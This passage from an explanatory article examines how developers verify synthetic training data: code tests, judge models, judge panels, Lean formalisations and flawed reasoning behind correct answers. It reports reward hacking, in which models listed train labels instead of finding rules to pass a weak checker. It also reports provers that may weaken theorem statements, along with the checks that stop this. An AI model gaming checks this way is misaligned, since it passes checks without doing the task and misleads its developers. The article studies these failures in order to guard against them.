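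The model's tests and the experts' tests agreed little more than chance would predict (kappa 0.07), while the junior and senior programmers' tests agreed with each other much more closely (kappa 0.77). If the 49% and the 0.07 refer to the same expert tests, only about 57% of the samples that passed the model's tests also passed the experts', so the model's tests barely separated good solutions from bad. Some of the disagreement may come from the experts' tests, however, because a solution can fail them for lacking error handling that the problem didn't require.

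The programmers judged 21% of the model's tests correct and complete. They judged another 53.6% correct but incomplete, which suggests that wrong solutions passed mainly because the tests missed cases.

Requiring a solution to pass more tests doesn't necessarily help. Gureja and colleagues raised the required number from one to four and had another language model rate the difficulty of the surviving problems. Fewer hard problems remained as the requirement rose. Faulty tests would explain this. Suppose each test wrongly fails a correct solution 5% of the time on easy problems and 20% of the time on hard ones, independently of the other tests. After one test, 95% of correct solutions to easy problems and 80% of correct solutions to hard ones would survive. After four, 81% and 41% would. If the dataset began with equal numbers of each, about two-thirds of the remaining solutions would be to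 easy problems.

Gureja and colleagues suggest accepting solutions that pass most of the tests, but only when the tests are thorough. With their simplest tests, lowering the pass mark mainly let in more bad solutions.

### Judge models

Rule-based checkers mostly make false rejections. Judge models can recognise an equivalent answer in unfamiliar wording, but they also accept many more wrong ones.

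In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that a rule-based checker and a judge model made when grading one model's answers to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Checker | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 52 (10.4% of all items) | 0 |
| Judge model | 81 (16.2% of all items) | 168 (33.6% of all items) |

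The percentages are shares of all 500 items. The false rejection rate is a share of the right answers only, and the false acceptance rate is a share of the wrong answers only, so both must be higher. The judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Since at least 81 answers were right, at most 419 were wrong, and the false acceptance rate was at least 168/419, or 40%. Since at least 168 were wrong, at most 332 were right, and the false rejection rate was at least 81/332, or 24%.

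This judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to at least 96%, however many of the 500 answers were right. A checker that accepted 70% of the answers at random would have a false acceptance rate of 70% and a false rejection rate of 30%, which add up to 100%. The judge's verdicts therefore carried almost no information about correctness. This is probably close to a worst case, because the judge model that Cai and colleagues describe for their training experiments has only 1.5 billion parameters. A much larger model would probably do better.

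In examples from Cai and colleagues, the judge wrongly accepted a response that miscopied the question and then printed a long row of empty answer boxes. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as the equal fraction 448/15625. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which judges, including GPT-4o, had false acceptance rates of 35% to 66.8% when a response opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

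Huang and colleagues found better judges, but tested them only on responses that Math-Verify had not accepted, since those are the ones where a judge could add something. About one in six of these responses was correct, so random guessing had a precision of 0.17. (In *TinyV*, which used a different checker and different problems, the share was 38.5%.) A general reasoning model with 7 billion parameters reached a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.59. The best judge trained for checking reached 0.90 and 0.86. The rules' 99% precision was measured on a set that included all the easy cases, so comparing it with these figures would make the judges look worse than they are.

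Huang and colleagues then combined the two methods, using the judge only on responses the rules had rejected. Recall was about 3 percentage points higher than with the rules alone, and precision stayed above 98%. They also warn that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't predict how well it holds up when a student model is trained to produce responses it accepts.

### Agreement among several models

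When no symbolic tool can check a question, developers sometimes ask several models and keep the question-answer pair only if they all approve. *SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions that a model writes about the scientific literature, using networks of papers that cite one another. For each pair, the pipeline draws four judges at random from a pool of 20 models. Each judge searches for evidence and decides whether the answer is correct and whether it is the only correct one.

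In *Self-Verified Distillation*, the same model writes solutions, judges them, and later trains on them. It writes up to eight per question, and each may need 15 approvals in a row to be accepted. On programming questions, training on the unfiltered solutions made the model worse, while training on the filtered ones made it better. So the filter selects better data, but this comparison doesn't measure how many accepted solutions are wrong.

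Requiring all the judges to accept an item looks very safe if they make their mistakes independently. If each judge accepts 20% of wrong items, the chance that four independent judges all accept a wrong item is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%.

But many models are likely to accept some of the same wrong answers, because those answers match a common misconception or the question has a natural misreading. Suppose that every judge accepts the same 10% of wrong items, and that the judges err independently on the rest, so that each accepts 20% of wrong items overall. Four judges will then accept about 10% of wrong items, compared with 20% for one judge, and forty judges would still accept 10%. If the judges' mistakes on right items are independent, the four will also reject about 19% of those, compared with 5% for one judge.

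Asking the same model again is an even weaker safeguard. Repeated votes can remove random errors, but if the model has learned something false, it will probably make the same error each time. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, the writer and the judge would also share that flaw.

Zheng and colleagues' pool of 20 models is more varied, but many of the models are successive versions or smaller variants of one another. Fourteen come from OpenAI and six from Anthropic, so about one panel in five will consist entirely of OpenAI models. Zheng and colleagues call the surviving pairs high-precision data, but a unanimous vote can't establish this without an estimate of how often the judges are all wrong at once.

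Gureja and colleagues had two judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini, each select solutions for training, and compared their choices with those of a test suite. Although the judges came from different companies, their selections overlapped by 49%, while each overlapped with the test suite's by about 33%. This small piece of evidence suggests that a checker of a different kind adds more independent information than another judge. It doesn't show that the judges shared mistakes, since they may have agreed on good solutions that the tests wrongly rejected.

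### Why the same checker is less safe on harder questions

The teacher gets fewer hard questions right, so a larger share of the accepted items is wrong even if the checker's error rates stay the same. The size of this effect depends on the checker. As an example with assumed error rates, two checkers each receive 1,000 candidates. Checker A, which resembles a good set of rules, accepts 90% of right items and 1% of wrong ones. Judge B accepts 95% of right items and 20% of wrong ones.

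| Candidates that are right | Checker | Right items accepted | Wrong items accepted | Errors among accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | A | 630 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 70% | B | 665 | 60 | 8% |
| 20% | A | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| 20% | B | 190 | 160 | 46% |

In general, if p is the share of candidates that are right, a the share of right items accepted and f the share of wrong items accepted, then:

errors among accepted items = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pa)

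Checker A is 90 times as likely to accept a right item as a wrong one, so it divides the ratio of wrong items to right ones by 90. Judge B divides it by only 4.75. When 70% of the candidates are right, the ratio starts at 3 to 7, and even B lowers it to about 1 to 11. When 20% are right, the ratio starts at 4 to 1, and B accepts nearly as many wrong items as right ones.

This is also why a checker's precision doesn't carry over from one dataset to another. Suppose a checker has 99% precision and 86% recall on responses of which 70% are right. Its false acceptance rate must then be about 2%. If it has the same recall and false acceptance rate on responses of which only 20% are right, its precision falls to about 91%.

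Error rates are also likely to be higher on harder problems. Huang and colleagues' rule-based checkers had lower recall on the most difficult mathematical dataset than on any of the other mathematical datasets, and a judge that can't solve a problem will have more trouble spotting a plausible wrong answer to it.

Retries also increase the chance that a checker will accept a wrong answer. If a teacher can't solve a problem and submits 20 wrong answers, the limit in Cheng and colleagues' pipeline, checker A has an 18% chance of accepting at least one and judge B has an almost 99% chance, assuming each checker's errors are independent. The hardest problems get the most retries, so they give the checker the most chances to accept a wrong answer.

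A developer with both checkers can accept an item if either one approves it, or only if both do. The first option, which Huang and colleagues use, recovers correct answers that the rules wrongly reject. If the two checkers' errors are independent, it accepts 99.5% of right items but also 20.8% of wrong ones, so when only 20% of the candidates are right, about 45% of the accepted items are wrong. Under the same assumptions, requiring both approvals accepts 85.5% of right items and 0.2% of wrong ones, and less than 1% of the accepted items are wrong. Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than for two judges, since rules tend to fail on formatting and judges on persuasive text.

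## What if the tool solved a different question from the one written?

A coat costs 40 after a 20% discount, and the shop now gives a further 20% discount. What does the coat cost? If the second discount comes off the current price, the coat costs 40 × 0.8 = 32. If it comes off the original price, which was 40 / 0.8 = 50, the two discounts add up to 40% and the coat costs 50 × 0.6 = 30.

A program can compute either number correctly. A solver can confirm that 32 is the only answer to one set of constraints and that 30 is the only answer to the other, and Lean will accept a proof of each. No calculation can determine which discount the shop meant. Most people would probably say 32, but they would be judging how shops use the word "further", which a symbolic tool cannot do.

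Here the question is ambiguous, and rewording it fixes the problem. More often, the question is clear but the formal statement doesn't match it.

### An audit of Lean problems

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a set of automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving models. Counting revised and repackaged editions, they covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a mechanical certificate, meaning a proof that the formal statement is broken in some definite way. (One passage of the paper gives 399.)

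Neither number is an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions are editions of one collection, miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements divided up differently, so their 74 findings count twice. One statement can also set off several checks. Most findings are only warnings. The largest group is 1,518 divisions where the program could not prove the divisor is never zero. When the researchers labelled 55 warnings from one collection by hand, 42 pointed to a real problem and 13 were false alarms.

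Half of the 398 (199 files, all in the ProverBench collection) declare a result as an axiom, so a prover could simply cite it. That is a serious fault in a test, but it doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the worded problem. Another 79 are counterexamples, which are better evidence of a bad translation.

### How the meaning changes

A translation can leave out a condition. One competition problem takes 997 points in a plane, colours the midpoint of every pair red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version didn't require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point, so the formal statement is false.

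Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that omissions like this typically make a problem easier, which is true when the missing condition is part of what the prover has to show. In one exercise on groups, the prover must find a prime number *p* with a certain property, but the Lean version omits "prime", so *p* = 1 works trivially. When the missing condition is something the prover was allowed to assume, however, the theorem is stronger than intended and can be false, as with the red points.

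A translation can also drop part of the question. A 1983 Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and then asks when equality holds. The version in miniF2F has only the inequality.

Number types can cause errors that are harder to see. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0 and 5 − 7 gives 0. One problem asks on which day *t*, from 1 to 6, the quantity *t*² − 12*t* + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But in the natural numbers 4 − 24 is 0, so the total is 180, and the same happens on the other five days. The formal statement says that the quantity is 160 exactly on day 2, so it is false even though the answer to the worded problem is right. Division can cause a similar error, because Lean defines any number divided by zero as 0.

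The oddest fault is the vacuous statement, whose conditions can't all hold. Ammanamanchi and colleagues work through an Olympiad problem from the CombiBench collection about an infinite sequence of the letters a and b that repeats with smallest period *N*, where *N* is greater than 2ⁿ and *n* is at least 1. The problem asks for a proof that at least *n* strings of a certain kind appear in the sequence. The definition of those strings turns out not to matter:

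1. To say that *N* is the smallest period, the Lean version requires that no number below *N* is a period.
2. The numbers below *N* include 0, because *N* is greater than 2.
3. Lean counts 0 as a period of every sequence, since moving a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged.
4. So the conditions require that 0 is not a period, although it always is.

Anything follows from a contradiction, so the short proof in the paper only derives the contradiction and uses no facts about the strings. Lean correctly accepts it. The fix is to require that no number *between 0 and N* is a period, and CombiBench now has a corrected version.

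These faults can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with certified faults. Two proving models had solved none of the faulty versions, which were unprovable, but one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2. In ProofNet, another of the five collections, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores.

### Tests that read only the formal statement

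A program can find some of these faults without looking at the worded question.

A counterexample search tries values that meet a theorem's conditions and checks whether the conclusion fails. Ammanamanchi and colleagues try small cases, such as whole numbers from −10 to 10 and short lists. For the problem about days, any search that includes *t* = 2 finds a counterexample. A counterexample proves that the formal statement is false, but failing to find one proves very little. The search also can't catch a wrong translation that happens to be true, such as 50 × 0.6 = 30.

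A theorem-proving system can also look for counterexamples when it can't find a proof. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several models work on parts of a proof and report why they are stuck. If a model reports that the target theorem looks false, the system tries to prove the theorem's negation and to construct an example that meets every condition but breaks the conclusion. It accepts that the theorem is false only if Lean accepts the proof or the counterexample.

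Across five benchmarks, MAESTRO showed in this way that 22 targets could not be proved as stated. Judging by the paper's descriptions, 16 of these are bad translations. In one, the problem is about *f*(1/2), but the Lean text `f 1/2` means *f*(1) divided by 2. In another, "the five points form a regular pentagon" became "the points can be visited in five equal steps", which is also true of an equilateral triangle with two corners used twice. Five of the 16 share one faulty definition of swapping two entries in a list, so the number of separate mistakes is closer to 12.

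The other 6 are faithful translations of claims that were already false. Two are algebra statements that need an extra condition, a third algebra statement relies on the wrong construction, one repeats a gap in the research paper it came from, and two are deliberately wrong demonstration programs. Lean's certificate looks the same in all 22 cases, so someone has to read the source to tell whether the mistake was there or in the translation.

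The 22 are also a minimum, because if a mistranslated theorem is still provable, the system proves it and counts it as a success. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a well-known case in which an AI system called Aristotle settled one of Paul Erdős's problems by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a useful warning, though plenty of correct training questions also have easy proofs.

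A vacuity test checks whether the conditions can all be true at once, as the solver did for Ana's impossible total of 30. Lean has no general procedure for this, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues use its standard proof commands to look for a contradiction among the conditions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) starts from a finished proof instead. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the conditions contradict each other.

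This test requires a proof, and it will miss a vacuous theorem if the proof argues from the conditions in the ordinary way. An example that meets all the conditions, like Ana's 7 pens and 2 notebooks, is better evidence that a theorem is not vacuous.

### What planted errors reveal

In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that plays an unfamiliar computer game, works out the rules, writes them in both Python and Lean, and proves statements such as "this level can't be won within 18 units of cost". To test their own checks, they planted faults in three such sets of rules and the proofs about them, then counted how many a Python checker caught and how many Lean and a separate audit of the theorem statements caught together.

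| Planted error | Python checker | Lean and statement audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid data supporting a proof | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Python and Lean rules that disagree | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Bound stated the wrong way round | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous theorem | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule of the game | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or outdated version of the rules | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Lean on its own would have accepted the six vacuous theorems. The audit flagged all of them, although catching six errors that the researchers planted doesn't show that it would catch every real one. The samples in the last two rows are small, but a larger test would also give zeros, because both methods compare a proof with the written rules and neither compares those rules with the game.

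The system also made such mistakes unprompted. In two of six runs, it produced a valid proof of a wrong minimum cost. On one level of the game, it proved that winning costs at least 20, when the true minimum is 19, because its version of the rules left out one way of collecting fuel. The researchers told the system only that a lower-cost win existed. It went back to the game, found the missing rule and proved the right bound.

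A wrong rule is also easier to find when you know which rules a proof relies on. Pan and colleagues gave a model a faulty set of rules and asked it to find a move on which the rules and the game differ. On the easier of two levels, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs without a list of the rules the proof used, and in 29 of 42 with one. On the harder level, it succeeded in 1 of 21 runs without the list and 3 of 21 with it.

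A game is a favourable case because a formal version can be tested against the game itself. A question written in words can't be run, so a person or a language model has to read it to check whether a formal statement matches it.

### Translating back into words

One way to check a translation is to reverse it. In Mei and Douglas's version, a language model translates the Lean statement back into English, without access to comments that might reveal the intended meaning. A second model compares this English with the original text. If the formal statement for the coat were 50 × 0.6, the first model might write "the price after taking 40% off 50", and the second would have a good chance of detecting that the original text doesn't mention 40%.

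Mei and Douglas combine this with the vacuity test, a direct comparison by another model, and a numerical check that evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. The numerical check is good at finding a wrong sign but poor at finding a wrong range. For instance, "*x*/*x* = 1 for every number *x*" passes unless the sample includes 0.

Back-translation can also miss contradictions between conditions. Mei and Douglas added the vacuity test because of a formula from a standard reference work on mathematical functions. The model rated the back-translation as faithful, but two of the conditions in the Lean version contradicted each other. Each condition can make sense in English on its own, so a reader who compares the sentences one at a time has no reason to check whether they can all be true together.

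The table gives their results on three sets of labelled statements, recalculated from their counts as false acceptance and false rejection rates.

| Test set | Combined checks: wrong accepted | GPT-5.5 alone: wrong accepted | Combined checks: correct rejected | GPT-5.5 alone: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own project | 5 of 289 (1.7%) | 28 of 289 (9.7%) | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | 3 of 106 (2.8%) | 10 of 106 (9.4%) | 38.4% | 11.4% |
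| ProofNet | 14 of 204 (6.9%) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined checks accept far fewer wrong statements than a single judge model, but they also reject many more correct ones. They do best on the researchers' own project, which partly consists of errors that had already come up in it and deliberate variations on them. ProofNet is probably a better guide to how the checks handle unfamiliar material, and 9.2% of the ProofNet statements that passed all the checks were still wrong.

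Some apparent false rejections may be labeling mistakes. Experts reviewed what the checks had flagged and found 61 defects among statements that Beyond Compilation had labeled correct.

### Comparing two formal versions

A developer can also have the question formalised twice, independently, and test whether the two versions agree. For the coat, one version might give 32 and the other 30, which would expose the ambiguity. If both translators assume the same discount, the versions will agree and the test will miss the ambiguity. As with panels of judge models, this check works only to the extent that the translators make different mistakes.

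For theorems, the usual test is whether Lean can derive the translation and an expert's version from each other. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, report that on 143 theorems from theoretical computer science, this test confirmed only 8 of their system's translations and 5 of a general-purpose system's. Many of the rest may be correct, because the test can't match separately written definitions of the same object, and 91 of the 143 expert versions contain such definitions.

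The test also has a logical problem. Any two proven theorems are trivially equivalent because both are true, so "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to Pythagoras's theorem. A useful test must therefore limit how much work Lean may do to get from one version to the other. Zhao and colleagues argue that any such limit would be ambiguous.

### Grading the match piece by piece

Zhao and colleagues' own audit tries to make the comparison with the wording systematic. Before it sees any Lean, a language model breaks the worded statement into parts, with a quotation for each, and a second call to the model reviews the result. A program then cuts both the wording and the Lean statement into objects, conditions and claims. The model pairs them up and says how each pair is related, and the program turns this into a grade:

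- **3:** the same content in the same form.
- **2:** an immediate rewording, such as a change of notation.
- **1:** a real change, but one from which the original can still be proved.
- **0:** anything else, such as leaving out part of what was to be proved. (Leaving out an assumption can still earn a 1, because a theorem that needs fewer assumptions implies the original.)

The whole statement gets the lowest grade given to any of its parts, and by default the system sends anything below 2 back for repair. Because the program counts the parts, a dropped condition shows up as a missing part, whereas a model reading the whole statement at once might overlook it. In one miniF2F problem about five numbers in a sequence, a missing pair of brackets left part of a sum outside the summation. A judge model approved the statement, but the audit found values that satisfied the Lean condition and not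 the worded one.

Zhao and colleagues compared the audit with a direct judge that used the same model, on 300 statements labelled by experts. The audit missed 19 of the 150 unfaithful statements, and the direct judge missed 27. But the audit also rejected 39 of the 150 faithful statements, while the direct judge rejected 8, so the audit was less accurate overall. Some of the audit's rejections were runs that had failed to produce a valid record. If those count as acceptances, the audit missed 26 unfaithful statements, practically the same as the direct judge.

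The audit looks much better after a relabelling. Zhao and colleagues re-examined all 300 statements under a stricter rule, which allows a statement to differ from the original only if a reader can see at a glance that the two are equivalent. They moved 56 statements from faithful to unfaithful. On the new labels, the audit missed 46 of 206 unfaithful statements and the direct judge missed 75. This comparison favours the audit because the stricter rule is built into it, though the direct judge's instructions also contained the rule. Only 8 of the 56 statements were not equivalent to the original. Another 36 were equivalent, but it took an argument to show it, and 12 relied on something the text didn't state.

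The strict rule makes sense for a reusable library of theorems, but a roundabout but equivalent formal statement is fine for a training question with a numerical answer, because the answer is the same.

All 46 misses had grade 2, meaning the model had labeled a real difference as a routine rewording. The program computes the grades exactly, but from a language model's reading of each part.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that language models were better at spotting missing or extra conditions than conditions and claims that were present but mistranslated. They gave the models 92 problems and asked about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines these two measures, the best result was 0.51 for missing or extra conditions and 0.18 for mistranslated conditions and claims.

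### Keeping the question fixed

A model can still weaken a faithful formal statement while trying to prove it, since this is often easier than proving the original. MAESTRO freezes the target theorem and its definitions before work starts, and checks that they are unchanged whenever a model edits the project. FYAN makes the statement read-only during the proof search. In their evaluation, Zhao and colleagues also check that the finished theorem still matches the original, that the proof adds no new axioms, and that Lean accepts it in a fresh run.

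Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend stating unproved problems in Lean with the keyword `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`. Lean users often mark a missing proof with `sorry`, but a prover can then cite the unproved statement as if it were a fact, which `proof_wanted` prevents. They also advise developers to switch off a feature that silently declares any unknown symbol, because it can turn a mistyped variable name into a new variable and produce a different theorem.

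These comparisons can be exact because both sides are formal. Comparison with a stored target would probably also have caught the theorems about wrong goals and outdated rules that Pan and colleagues' checks let through. However, if the target was mistranslated before it was stored, the mistake remains.

### Which faults need a reader?

A program can detect a mismatch between the written question and its formal statement if the mismatch shows up in the formal statement. It can look for contradictory conditions, small counterexamples, subtraction that may stop at zero, variables that the theorem never uses, and changes made since the statement was approved. The search can fail, but if it finds a contradiction or a counterexample, that is enough to show that the formal statement is faulty.

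Other faults produce a formal statement that is true and consistent but doesn't match the original question. The triangle problem is still a valid theorem without its second half, and 30 is a plausible price. Only a comparison with the original wording can reveal these faults. A language model can do a fair part of that comparison, especially when part of the question is missing, but a symbolic tool can't rule out the errors the model makes in doing so.

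Some cases depend on what the reader may assume. One textbook exercise in the 300-statement test is to prove a result about operators on a type of space, and the Lean version adds the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. The experts accepted the addition because the textbook assumes this throughout. The audit rejected it because the exercise itself doesn't include it. The audit's verdict seems right for training data, since the student model is given the question without the book.

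A reader can also find that the written question is wrong. One ProverBench problem gives a formula for the whole-number solutions of an equation with two of its terms swapped. A perfect translation would reproduce the mistake, so the reader has to check the mathematics as well as whether the translation matches the question.

When a teacher model has written the question, there is no textbook or author to consult, so the only standard is how someone would understand the words without other context. Reviewers can apply this standard by solving the worded question without seeing the code, as the auditors of VeRA's problems did. In the coat question, where the stored answer is 30, a reviewer who answers 32 has found the fault, but one who happens to read "further" the way the translator did will also answer 30 and miss it.

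## Does a correct answer show that the reasoning behind it is sound?

Pens cost 3, notebooks cost 5, and Ana buys 9 items for 31. Suppose a student model works out the number of notebooks like this:

1. If all 9 items were pens, they would cost 9 × 3 = 21.
2. That leaves 31 − 21 = 10.
3. A notebook costs 5, so Ana bought 10 / 5 = 2 notebooks.

The answer is right, but the trace contains two mistakes that cancel. Nine pens cost 27, and swapping a pen for a notebook adds only 2 to the bill, so the last step should divide by 2. Correcting only the multiplication gives 4 / 5 = 0.8 notebooks, and correcting only the division gives 10 / 2 = 5. With a total of 33, the same reasoning gives 2.4 notebooks instead of 3.

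A checker that compares the final answer with the reference answer accepts this trace because it reads only the 2. For the same reason, it accepts:

- a guess, such as "She probably bought 2, and 7 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 31, so that works", which doesn't rule out other answers
- an unproved step, such as "The notebooks must cost 10 altogether", which is true but comes with no reason
- a shortcut, such as trying 0, 1 and 2 notebooks and stopping at the first number that fits (trying all ten possible numbers would be a proof)

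Either kind of training then reinforces the whole trace, mistakes included.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four annotators examine correct answers from a small model trained with final-answer rewards. They counted 131 flaws of six kinds in the reasoning. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, and 15 were mistakes that didn't affect the answer, like finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value.

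In 21 cases, the right expression appeared after muddled work that didn't lead to it. Mang and colleagues call these "miracle steps" and suspect that the model had memorised the answers. When they made it answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. This fits memorisation, but the model may also have learned to estimate answers well.

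### How often it happens

In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students judged the solutions that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, gave to 146 competition problems. Only 58 of the models' 117 correct answers (49.6%) had sound reasoning, and none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did.

Some of the problems came from OpenMathReasoning, a dataset that developers reportedly use for fine-tuning. Of the 52 correct answers to these, 42.3% had flawed reasoning. (The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the flawed share, but its results table gives that as the sound share.)

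Such figures depend on how strict the judges are. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), annotators could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, while Mang and colleagues counted these as one of their six kinds of error. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) were told to forgive a small, easily fixed slip but to fail a proof that skips heavy algebra, even if it outlines the method.

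The largest measurement for newer models is in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which covers 3,528 solutions by 11 models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three judge models flagged the solutions that they judged had replaced an essential step with a shortcut. The flagged share of correct answers was highest for GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model, at 44.1%, and lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 8.2%. For GPT-5.5 it was 21%. In most of the flagged physics solutions, the model guessed a formula. In most of the flagged chemistry solutions, it guessed the answer and checked that it was consistent with the question.

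Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, so they aren't comparable with the shares of correct answers.

Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts found in a sample of 300 solutions. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. If both error rates applied to every set of solutions, the panel would overestimate any true rate below about 30%. GPT-5.5's measured rate of 21% would then correspond to a true rate of about 9%, and GPT-4.1's 44.1% to about 61%. The error rates clearly vary, since the panel flagged so few textbook solutions,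 but only the highest measured rates look safe to treat as lower bounds.

Some shortcuts are sound reasoning. One problem in the study asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves the answer is right. The trace is sound, and whether it is good training data depends on whether the developer wants to teach number theory or problem solving by any valid means.

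Flawed reasoning can also pass checks stricter than comparing answers. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline in which judge models check a solution step by step. On science questions from GPQA, the pipeline approved 105 solutions, 92 of which had the right answer. A language model outside the pipeline rejected the reasoning in 25 of those 92 (27%). No person reviewed the steps, so that figure rests on one model's judgment. Some smaller models accepted about 90% of the same 105 solutions, and their verdicts agreed with each other no more than chance would predict.

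### Giving the model the answer

If flawed steps came from not knowing the answer, a developer could fix them by giving the teacher the reference answer and asking for the steps. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the answer helps, using four models. When the models had to find faulty steps in existing solutions, knowing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the one significant gain was tiny.

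The models also wrote their own reasoning for 125 problems from each of four datasets, and an automatic measure scored its quality. The answer helped all four models on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. It did not consistently help on the other three datasets, and on grade-school mathematics none of the 16 reported scores went up.

Ling and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the answer doesn't cause the flaws. That conclusion is a bit strong for results from four models and automatic scores, but the results give developers little reason to expect better traces from giving the teacher the answer. Doing so also makes the final-answer check almost useless, because the teacher can copy the answer onto the end of any trace.

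One system, CRAFT, has a model write five reasoning traces per question, removes steps that differ from the rest, and builds a new trace from what remains. This should remove occasional mistakes, but a mistake that appears in most of the traces will probably stay.

### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to pass a checker without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker accepts any output that sorts the puzzle's trains correctly.

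Some models simply listed the eastbound trains (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on). The list sorts every train correctly but contains no rule. Other outputs had the form of a rule but only named particular cars. GPT-5 Nano took such shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles (74%) and found a real rule on only 3%. The larger GPT-5 took a shortcut on one of the 250. For GPT-5 Mini, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 at the lowest reasoning effort to 59 at the highest.

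To detect the shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list that mentions train 0 fails.

They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps each, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check. In the first run, the score under the original checker kept rising after about step 250 while the score under the renaming check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the checker differed, this is good evidence that the weak original checker caused the shortcuts, although it comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

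Helff and colleagues also claim that only models trained with verifiable rewards show this behaviour. None of the models they class as trained without such rewards took shortcuts, but neither did two of the Olmo models trained with them. Such training evidently can produce the behaviour but doesn't always.

The renaming check works because the model's output is a rule that a program can apply to new names. Changing Ana's total to 33 exposes the faulty trace in much the same way, but only if a program can rerun the trace's method, which it can't do if the output is just the number 2.

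### Checking each step with a symbolic tool

Checking Ana's trace with a calculator would catch the error in 9 × 3 = 21 but not the one in 10 / 5 = 2, where the arithmetic is right and only the reason for dividing by 5 is wrong.

A solver can miss that mistake too. The trace implies that the notebooks cost 10 altogether, which happens to be true, so a solver that tests whether this follows from the conditions of the question will approve it, however the student arrived at it. A useful check has to test whether each step follows from the facts it relies on.

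*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three known facts: A, "if A then B" and "if B then C". A model correctly derives B from A and "if A then B". It then derives C from B and "if A then B", when it should have used "if B then C". The solver checks whether the facts used in each step can all be true while the conclusion is false. In the first step they cannot ("unsat"), so the step is valid. In the second they can ("sat"), so the step is invalid, even though C does follow from the full list of facts.

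The solver takes little compute, but it needs every step in formal language, and most reasoning in words is not written that way. In Gupta and colleagues' pipeline, the judge models classified 4,547 faults they had found in solutions. Hidden assumptions made up 44.4%, misapplied theorems 24.6% and invented citations 14.9%. Only 11.2% were arithmetic mistakes, which a calculator can catch. Nobody checked these classifications, but they suggest that checking the calculations alone would miss most faults.

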